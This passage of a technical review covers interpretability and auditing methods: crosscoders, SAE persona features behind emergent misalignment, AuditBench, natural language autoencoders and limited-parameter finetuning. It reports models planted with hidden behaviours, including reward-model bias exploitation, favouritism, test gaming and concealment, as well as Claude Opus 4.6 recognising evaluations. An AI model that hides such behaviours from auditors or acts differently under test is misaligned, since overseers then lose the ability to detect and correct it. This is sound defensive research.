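If the vectors have lengths 0.9 and 0.1, $R_i$ is 0.9 and the feature belongs mostly to A. Lengths of 0.6 and 0.6 give 0.5, which indicates a shared concept, and lengths of 0 and 0.8 give 0, which indicates a concept that only B has.

Training minimizes the SAE loss extended to two models:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}^A-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^A\|_2^2 + \|\mathbf{x}^B-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^B\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i h_i\left(\ell_i^A+\ell_i^B\right)$$

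The penalty makes features exclusive by adding the two lengths. Suppose $\mathbf{d}_i^A$ has length 1. Giving $\mathbf{d}_i^B$ a length of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum. If the penalty joined the two vectors into one, with length $\sqrt{1^2+0.1^2}$, the same change would add only 0.005. The sum therefore pushes small decoder vectors to zero much harder than the joined length would.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The features fell into three clear groups: shared, base only and fine-tuned only. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features, most of which the researchers couldn't readily interpret. A few thousand shared features had decoder vectors pointing in unrelated or opposite directions in the two models. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts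 differently from the base model.

### Shared concepts that look exclusive

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the same penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model.

The first is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1.0 to a chat model's activations and 0.2 to the base model's, always in the same proportion, and that $\lambda$ is 0.4. The correct value of $R$ is 1/1.2, or 0.83. Rebuilding the base model's part in full would reduce the squared error by 0.04 but add a penalty of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The penalty for rebuilding any fraction of it would also exceed the reduction in error. Training therefore sets the base decoder vector to zero and keeps 0.8 of the chat model's part, so $R$ becomes 1. The concept now appears exclusive to the chat model, and the base model's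 0.2 is left in the reconstruction error.

In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two features, one for each model. If both decoder vectors have length 1, a single shared feature with a value of 1 has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Two exclusive features have penalties of 1 each, which also total 2. The reconstruction is identical too, so the loss doesn't favor the shared feature.

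To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues multiply a feature's values by its chat decoder vector and find the scale factor that best fits the result to the base model's activations. They do the same for the chat model, then divide the base model's factor by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They then repeat the calculation on the reconstruction errors, where a high ratio indicates shrinkage, and on the reconstructions, where a high ratio indicates decoupling. In the shrinkage example, the crosscoder leaves 0.2 of the concept in each model's error, so the error ratio is 1, far above the researchers' limit of 0.2.

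A crosscoder trained with the usual penalty on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B had 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat model, but most failed this test. The proposed fix replaces the penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features instead of their size. Small decoder vectors then add no penalty, and representing a shared concept with two features uses up two of the allowed active features instead of one. Most of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test.

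The repaired features also account for more of the difference in behaviour. The researchers added the chat model's version of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much closer this brought the predictions to the chat model's normal ones. Near the start of a response, the half of the candidate features with the highest relative chat length closed 50 percent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 percent. In the crosscoder with the usual penalty, ranking by relative length didn't identify the important features at all. The interpretable features in the BatchTopK crosscoder included ones for false statements by the user, questions about the model's feelings, and several reasons for refusing a request.

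BatchTopK is itself biased toward shared features. A shared feature that reduces each model's error by 0.6 has a total benefit of 1.2, so BatchTopK favors it over an exclusive feature that reduces one model's error by 1.0. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues describe the same competition in crosscoders with the usual penalty in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. The exclusive features those crosscoders learned fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. This is probably because an exclusive feature has to explain more to be learned.

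### Comparing models with different architectures

Both biases matter more when the models come from different companies and have little in common. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* was the first study to use crosscoders on such models. It compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

The models in each pair divide text into tokens differently. One may treat "1989" as a single token while the other splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken matched the shortest runs of tokens that spelled the same text in both models and used the activation at the last token of each run. They trained each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web text and half from conversations.

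The directions of a feature's two decoder vectors reveal little about whether two models share a concept if the models started from different random weights. Such models have no common coordinates, so even a truly shared concept would normally point in unrelated directions. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared two different architectures and found many supposedly shared features whose two vectors had a cosine similarity near zero. It treats this as a sign that crosscoders overestimate what the models share, but truly shared features would normally give the same result.

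Jiralerspong and Bricken made 5 percent of the 131,072 features (6,554) exclusive to each model by design and left the other 117,964 shared. An exclusive feature's decoder vector for the other model is always zero, and only its own model's reconstruction error affects its training. In an ordinary crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average $R$ of only 0.89.

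The drawback is that $R$ is no longer evidence that only one model has a concept, because every reserved feature has an $R$ of exactly 0 or 1, including any that represent a concept both models have. The researchers also chose the number 6,554 before training, so it doesn't measure how much the models differ. In a test on synthetic activations with 102 exclusive concepts, the new design recovered more of these concepts than an ordinary crosscoder but usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety work, where missing a concept is worse than a false alarm.

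### Checking the features by steering

Researchers steer a model by adding a feature's decoder vector to the model's activations, or subtracting it, and then read what the model writes. The table shows the effects of steering with four features from the study.

| Model | Feature | When added | When subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answer about Tiananmen Square | More truthful answer, where the unsteered model refuses |
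| Llama-3.1-8B | American exceptionalism | Strong claims of American superiority | No interpretable change |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refuses even a sandwich recipe | Attempts copyrighted text, but mostly invents it |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship |

Qwen also had narrower features for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and the claim that Chinese loans are a debt trap. The ordinary crosscoder for Llama and Qwen found only one of the political features, a version of the broad Chinese one that was less exclusive to Qwen. Another feature in GPT-OSS-20B made it say it was ChatGPT.

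To test the main features, the researchers steered the models at a range of strengths on 30 prompts and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers. Steering the Chinese Communist Party feature had a strong effect in Qwen and almost none in Llama, and the reverse was true for the American exceptionalism feature. When the prompts were about other countries, the steered models still brought up the Chinese Communist Party or American greatness, so these features don't represent propaganda or national pride in general.

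The researchers also measured exclusivity without the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a feature's decoder vector. They then steered each model with its own version of the vector. Claude rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. All the political features received the maximum exclusivity score of 5.

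That score is less convincing than it looks, because a feature also gets a 5 if the map translates it badly. In one of the study's examples, steering with a Llama feature for floating islands made Llama write about them, but steering with the translated feature made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The feature scored 5, though Qwen very likely has a concept of a floating island.

### Limits of the cross-architecture study

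Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most features in the exclusive sets don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the method only as a first screening. They also distinguish a representation from a concept. They claim that Qwen has a direction for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that affects its output and has no direct linear counterpart in Llama, but Llama can still have the concept.

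The results also depend on the training run. Across five runs with different seeds or different numbers of reserved features, the broad Chinese feature appeared every time, the American exceptionalism feature four times, and the narrower Chinese features two or three times. The method performed poorly in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, and it can't show whether a difference came from deliberate training or arose by accident from the data.

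The researchers expected the political features because of prior work, but they hadn't known about the copyright mechanism, so it is the study's best evidence that the method can find something nobody was looking for. Even this feature had to pass a filter, though. A language model flagged features whose descriptions might relate to harm, such as censorship, deception or dangerous advice, and the researchers prioritized those. If a chatbot gave worse advice to customers who mentioned a competitor, the relevant feature might be described as "names of rival companies", and this filter could easily miss it.

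### Persona features behind broad misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change how often a model uses a concept it already had. A crosscoder may classify such a concept as shared, with an $R$ near 0.5, so a search limited to exclusive features would miss it. Researchers can detect the change by running both models' activations through an ordinary SAE and comparing how strongly each feature fires.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by training on 6,000 examples of bad advice on a single subject, such as health or car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for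 quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from its original training. For each feature, they calculated the average value on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{h}_i^{\text{after}} - \bar{h}_i^{\text{before}}$$

The researchers ranked the features by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, steered GPT-4o with the top 1,000, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest of the ten was number 10 in the ranking. It fires on speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others represent sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned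 models.

This may explain why narrow training had such broad effects. GPT-4o probably learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. The fine-tuning rewards bad car advice, and strengthening a malicious or sarcastic character makes such advice more likely, but that character also behaves badly on other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation by extracting the relevant directions before anyone had created a misaligned version of the model.

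The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the models' misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared in the test answers at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. However, the researchers already knew which of the 2.1 million features to watch, and an auditor looking for an unfamiliar problem wouldn't.

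Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An auditor could read 100 descriptions in an afternoon and would probably find a toxic persona suspicious. But the researchers still needed a way to measure the misbehaviour to find out which features caused it, and they don't know how well that step would work for an unknown problem. They also call this a relatively easy case, because the misbehaviour was prominent, was easy to reproduce and came from a short, narrow fine-tuning.

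The ranking can also fill up with features for the subject of the fine-tuning data. After training on car advice, for instance, features for engines and brakes may become more active whether the advice was good or bad. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) removes most of this effect by comparing the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data about the same subject. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes another approach, in which the SAE is fine-tuned in stages, changing the data and the model separately before combining the changes. This helps show whether a feature changed because of the new text or the new model.

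### What a comparison leaves out

If both models have the same flaw to the same degree, comparing them won't reveal it. Wang and colleagues found that an internal version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to comply with every request, recommended suicide to users without being asked. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data made this worse, so comparing the model before and after could have detected the increase. If the behaviour had stayed the same, the features behind it would have changed little or not at all.

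Comparing less closely related models can help. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is a Qwen3 8B model that DeepSeek trained further, so it may well have inherited its Chinese Communist Party feature from Qwen. The comparison with GPT-OSS-20B revealed this feature, which a comparison with Qwen would probably have classified as shared. But comparing models can't reveal a flaw that all the available models have learned from similar web text.

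A crosscoder can also fail to learn a feature for a change that is too rare or too small. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, found that ordinary crosscoders consistently miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning because these effects contribute so little to the reconstruction error. Their version adds a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations, which only the non-shared features can reduce. They also train it partly on both models' answers to general prompts. In ten models with traits that researchers had planted, such as a false belief or a secret word, the three features most exclusive to one model included ones that controlled the trait.

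This success depends partly on the traits affecting ordinary text. *Diff Mining* (2026) also relies on this, but it compares the probabilities that two models assign to the next token and doesn't use a dictionary. On models with hidden biases, one pass over the text produced tokens related to about a third of the biases.

Some changes may not show up on ordinary text. Suppose a model behaves differently only after a particular phrase that occurs once in 10 million tokens. The phrase would appear about ten times in 100 million tokens of training data, which is probably too few for a crosscoder to learn a feature.

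## Auditing a language model for behaviour nobody described in advance

An open-ended audit needs only one model, unlike a crosscoder, and starts without a list of suspected behaviours. The auditor questions the model, may also read or change its activations, and then has to state what the model does that it shouldn't.

Auditors are hard to judge by their real audits, because an auditor who reports nothing may have examined a harmless model or missed a dangerous flaw. Researchers therefore train a hidden behaviour into a model, give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is, and count the audit as a success if the auditor names it. This is a recovery test that uses a planted behaviour instead of a withheld label.

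### How AuditBench plants and scores behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular contexts. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

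The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In one, the model learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the other, it learned from 40,000 invented documents that describe the behaviour as a known trait of a fictional model called PRISM-4, whose identity it then adopted. Many of the models revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. The milder version of this training had the model imitate answers that don't reveal the behaviour, and the stronger version also penalized answers that do. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two versions of this further training gave 56 models.

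The auditor is an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model, and each configuration gives it one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must list ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model, or 896 times per tool.

Allowing ten guesses is lenient because the scoring doesn't penalise the nine wrong ones. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate all ten. Llama also has quirks of its own, so a guess that counts as wrong may describe real behaviour.

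### Which tools helped

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automated tester (Petri) | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools only query the model. In text completion, the model continues raw text without the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues from there. These tools helped only when a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and the agent received all the results, not when they were used one prompt at a time.

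Five other tools used the model's internals: SAE features, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which translates an activation directly into likely output words) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations). Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| Behaviour planted with | Resistance training | Internal tools compared with chat alone |
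|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| Conversations | Milder | About 34% for both |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

The best tool overall, text completion in batches, was also uneven. It found the behaviour in 87 and 83 percent of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents, probably because those models had practiced continuing raw text. Its overall rate was 58 percent, which implies an average of only about 31 percent for the models trained on conversations. In the hardest group, trained on conversations and with stronger resistance training, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best tool there improved on it by only 2.1 points. An auditor can't know beforehand which of these groups a real model resembles.

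SAEs helped little in any group, but they did help the agent find one behaviour. A document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user discussed specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, which pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. Activation oracles did better (14 of 16), as did two of the query-only tools (15 of 16). This model was one of the 12 the researchers used to tune their tools, so it is a favourable case.

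User sampling, in which the model writes user messages, exposed its favoritism toward Anthropic's researchers. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model answered users from different companies. This worked in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the internal tools helped. The auditor hadn't listed employers as a possible trigger, and open-ended audits are meant to find such unlisted triggers.

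### Evidence that the agent did not use

With some tools, the agent got good evidence but still didn't guess the behaviour correctly. One model wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. It had an SAE feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could use text completion one prompt at a time, it never did. Steering toward honesty made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

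The success rates therefore measure how well each tool worked when Claude Haiku 4.5 used it. A more capable agent might have followed up the programming feature properly. Query-only tools did best, which is good evidence about what helped this agent but weaker evidence about how much could be learned from the activations.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found a defect that nobody had planted. They had a language model read 11,060 audit transcripts and look for odd behaviour other than the planted one. It found that some models finished an answer and then invented the user's reply. This happened in 20 percent of the transcripts, almost all from models with the stronger resistance training. The cause was an error in the training data, where about 11 percent of the examples gave a user's message as the answer to learn. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every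 experiment. Reading the output was enough to find this behaviour, but the behaviour was very common.

### Turning activations into text and back

SAE features need interpretation before an agent can do much with them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that produces readable text directly. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. It works in four steps:

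1. The model under study reads some text, and the researchers record its activation $\mathbf{x}$ at one token and rescale it to length 1.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives $\mathbf{x}$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation $z$ of fewer than 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only $z$ and produces a new activation, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}(z)$.
4. Training changes both copies to reduce the reconstruction error:

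$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}(z)\|_2^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original activations from the explanations. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is a series of discrete words. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones with lower reconstruction error more likely.

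An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first train both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of short texts. After this, the reconstructions usually explain 30 to 40 percent of the variance, and joint training raises this to 60 to 80 percent. A penalty for drifting too far from the initial style keeps the explanations readable, but the loss doesn't reward them for being true.

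### Audits with and without the explanations

The researchers tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Invented documents had taught it about a fictional study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the study claimed that reward models prefer it. An auditing agent succeeded only if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases, so noticing a behaviour such as the added chocolate wasn't enough.

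Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of runs with an NLA and in less than 3 percent without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, saw the chocolate and ran the NLA on the answer. The resulting explanations mentioned known biases of reward models. SAE features revealed the habit of adding chocolate but not the motive.

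That is at least a fourfold improvement, although the agents still failed in more than five runs out of six. They also had help that a real auditor would lack, because the researchers applied the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but never reward models. An auditor could try several layers, which would take more resources, or use the extended NLA from *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), which reads 28 layers at once.

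Access to the training text helped agents more than the NLA did. Agents that could search the original text, including the invented documents, found the fictional study almost immediately, and adding an NLA did not help them further.

### Signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to check whether a model represents a scenario as a test. This can undermine any behavioural audit, because the model may behave differently in real use. They took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as test-aware if the explanation of any of these tokens referred to an evaluation.

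By this measure, Opus 4.6 was test-aware in 16 percent of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, although it never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26 percent for SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and under 1 percent for real conversations on claude.ai. It was above 5 percent in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its written responses.

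As expected, the measure also rose when the researchers steered the model toward a representation of being tested and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic never raised it. These results support using the measure to compare evaluations, but the percentages themselves are less reliable. With 50 explanations per response, a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 explanations would wrongly flag about 5 percent of responses. The measure can also be too low. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 openly voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than the NLA detected it, probably because the 50 explained tokens are a tiny part of a long response.

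### Invented details

NLA explanations often include false details. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a rabbit, an explanation quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme are more reliable than specific ones, and that claims recurring at several tokens are more likely to be true. They recommend reading for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

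In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 percent of the claims in the NLAs' explanations. In one example from Qwen, the text gave the real name behind a stage name. The explanation correctly described the text as giving a real name, but the name it included was invented. A claim without support in the text can still be right about the activation, which may represent words the model expects next, but that is unlikely to explain an invented name.

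More training doesn't solve the problem of false claims. In the original study, their rate stayed about the same during training, while in reruns by Lek and colleagues on three open models, invented claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the objective is at fault because text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still misdescribe it, just as a nickname can pick out a person without describing them.

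An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) supports this argument. It used an NLA's reconstructor to judge which of several explanations best fitted an activation. The correct explanation beat explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat copies of itself with one claim made false only 60 percent of the time, and with a standard error of 6.7 points, that result could be chance. The experiment had just 35 of these harder cases. It also treated the NLA's original explanations as true, which is doubtful given the figures on invented claims.

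The explanations may not help to predict behaviour either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave an agent a transcript and asked whether a change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. The agent could query an NLA, an activation oracle or an SAE up to five times. According to Bazzani and Mossing, none of these tools made the agent's predictions better than they were with the transcript alone. An auditor who gets an idea from an NLA therefore still has to test it on the model.

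### Whether words can carry a concept that has no word

A concept with no name can still be described. No single word describes Simon and Zou's feature 7653, but "two conserved positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain" describes it well enough. An NLA can use hundreds of tokens for each activation, so the lack of a word for a concept doesn't by itself prevent the NLA from describing it.

An NLA's explanations can also contain information that the model can't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language. For nearly all of the 32 ways they phrased the question, the model answered more accurately from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the original text. These concepts all have ordinary names, so the experiment shows that an NLA can reveal knowledge the model doesn't report, but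 not that it can reveal unnamed concepts.

If a concept is too hard to describe, the two copies could develop a private code for it, such as an odd choice of words that only the reconstructor can decode. Reconstruction would then succeed, but a human would learn nothing from reading the explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing explanations and translating them into French, which should destroy such a code. Reconstruction got only slightly worse on average, so there is little sign of a widespread code, but a code for a few rare concepts would hardly affect the average.

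If the NLA has no code for the concept, the concept stays in the reconstruction error. An NLA leaves 20 to 40 percent of the variance unexplained, which could include many rare concepts. The auditor can at least search this error as they would an SAE's.

Training may also fail to reward a partial description, which is often the best one available for an unnamed concept. Lek and colleagues show that the lowest average error the reconstructor can reach, given explanation $z$, is

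$$2-2\|\boldsymbol{\mu}(z)\|_2$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}(z)$ is the average of the activations that $z$ could describe. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The explanation "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities, but east and west cancel out, so $\boldsymbol{\mu}(z)$ is zero and the error is 2, the same as with no explanation. Real activations will rarely cancel so exactly, but the example shows that useful information can earn no reward.

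Activation oracles can fail to name even ordinary words. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained models to keep a word such as "leaf" or "moon" secret. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94 percent of the time. Oracles trained on the model that was hiding the word named it only 35 percent of the time, although a simple classifier could still detect it in their activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that a model with a backdoor might similarly be unable to express the trigger in words, even when other methods can detect it.

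None of these studies planted a concept that has no short description, so the question remains open. Researchers could settle part of it by training a model to use an arbitrary rule that is hard to put into words, then checking whether the reconstructor can recover the part of the activation that encodes the rule from the text.

### Finding a behaviour without its trigger

Sometimes an auditor can describe a bad behaviour but can't guess what sets it off. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, developed a test for this situation. They train the model briefly on a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but allow only a small, random share $p$ of the trainable parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour should need less change to show it everywhere. They measure this by

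$$R = \frac{\text{behaviour score after training a share } p}{\text{behaviour score after training all of them}}$$

and compare the result with other models or other behaviours. If the score is 45 with 5 percent of the parameters and 60 with all of them, $R$ is 0.75. The limit matters because a model that is free to change all its parameters learns almost any behaviour, and one that can change too few learns nothing.

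The researchers first planted five behaviours in models, such as leaving out safety warnings, that appeared only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten standard attacks couldn't distinguish these models from harmless controls. Training 5 percent of the parameters distinguished them for all five behaviours, even though the training examples never included the trigger. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the original model they were built on, using examples related but not identical to the planted behaviour. The researchers had selected those seven partly because they showed their behaviour clearly.

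The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. Another team's large search over prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but had found no prompts that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5 percent of the parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

To test the chatbot that gives worse advice to customers who mention a competitor, an auditor could train on examples of bad advice without thinking of competitors. But the auditor would still have to suspect bad advice, and a positive result wouldn't show which customers get it. Kane and colleagues also haven't established how often the method gives false positives or false negatives. The most informative share of parameters varied between behaviours, so an auditor would have to try several shares.

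### Planted behaviours and natural ones

Success rates for planted behaviours are useful only if natural flaws are about as easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way researchers plant a behaviour affects how easily it can be found. They used seven training methods to give small models three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Internal tools still detected a habit much more easily in some models than in others. Detection was often especially hard when the researchers had worked the habit into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise. It was usually harder still in models that had picked up the habit by imitating another model. This suggests that the usual planted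 behaviours are too easy to find.

There is also evidence that planting a behaviour can make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 released models with a hidden decision rule, for example about whether to buy a car. The training had reduced the models' chat quality to 86 percent of the original model's and made their written reasoning easy to tell apart from the original's. Retraining with a gentler method repaired most of this damage. The hidden rule also tended to become easier to detect with the logit lens in the models whose general abilities recovered most.

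The error could therefore go in either direction, and auditors can't correct for it by simply lowering a success rate.

### One discovery or a limit on what was missed

Suppose a model represents 30 important concepts that nobody has labeled, and a search returns 100 candidates, of which three are real. A biologist who tests all 100 makes three discoveries, which are still valid even though the search missed the other 27 concepts. In the Alzheimer's study, one candidate, fragment length, was enough. But if the 30 concepts are dangerous behaviours, an auditor with the same results has missed 27 of them.

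An auditor therefore needs an upper limit on the share of behaviours missed, and AuditBench can't provide a tight one. Even an agent that named all 14 behaviours could still miss up to 19 percent of similar behaviours, by the same calculation as for withheld concepts. The 896 runs per tool don't lower this limit because they repeat the same 14 behaviours.

Researchers may also be unable to tell from an average over runs how much repeating an audit would help. A success rate of 50 percent could mean that the agent finds each behaviour in half of its runs, in which case four independent runs would together find about 94 percent of the behaviours. It could also mean that the agent always finds the same half of the behaviours and never finds the rest, so more runs would find nothing new. Researchers should report the results for each behaviour, as Sheshadri and colleagues do.

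### What carries over from proteins

Methods developed on proteins will probably work even better on language models. Retraining with another seed, comparing with a scrambled model and testing a description on new inputs all work the same way. An auditor can also test a suspicion on a thousand prompts in minutes, while a biologist may need weeks in a laboratory. Tests on prompts don't depend on the SAE or NLA that suggested the suspicion.

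Training data can provide outside confirmation too. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA explanations showed it treating the user as a native speaker of that language long before it switched. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they later found some that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. They had already noticed the behaviour, so the NLA only helped them find its cause.

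The objection is that these checks test only what the search has found. Swiss-Prot contains hundreds of concepts that biologists recorded without any interest in SAEs, whereas AuditBench has 14 behaviours, chosen by the people who also built and tuned the tools. A nanobody also melts at the same temperature whether or not anyone is studying it, but a language model may behave differently in a test. Training a model to hide its behaviour made the internal tools in AuditBench less useful.

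The comparison with biology is more useful for judging whether a particular finding is real than for estimating how much the search missed. An auditor can check a feature or a suspected behaviour at least as well as a biologist can, as long as the test prompts resemble real use. But the share of protein concepts that a method finds doesn't indicate what share of dangerous behaviours it would find.

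Natural behaviours that someone else has already found would make better test cases than planted ones. For example, one team discovered the false claims about running code by searching over prompts, and another then used them to test a different method. A large collection of such behaviours, withheld from the people who build auditing tools, would be the closest equivalent to Swiss-Prot. It would still leave out any behaviour that a search over prompts can't trigger.
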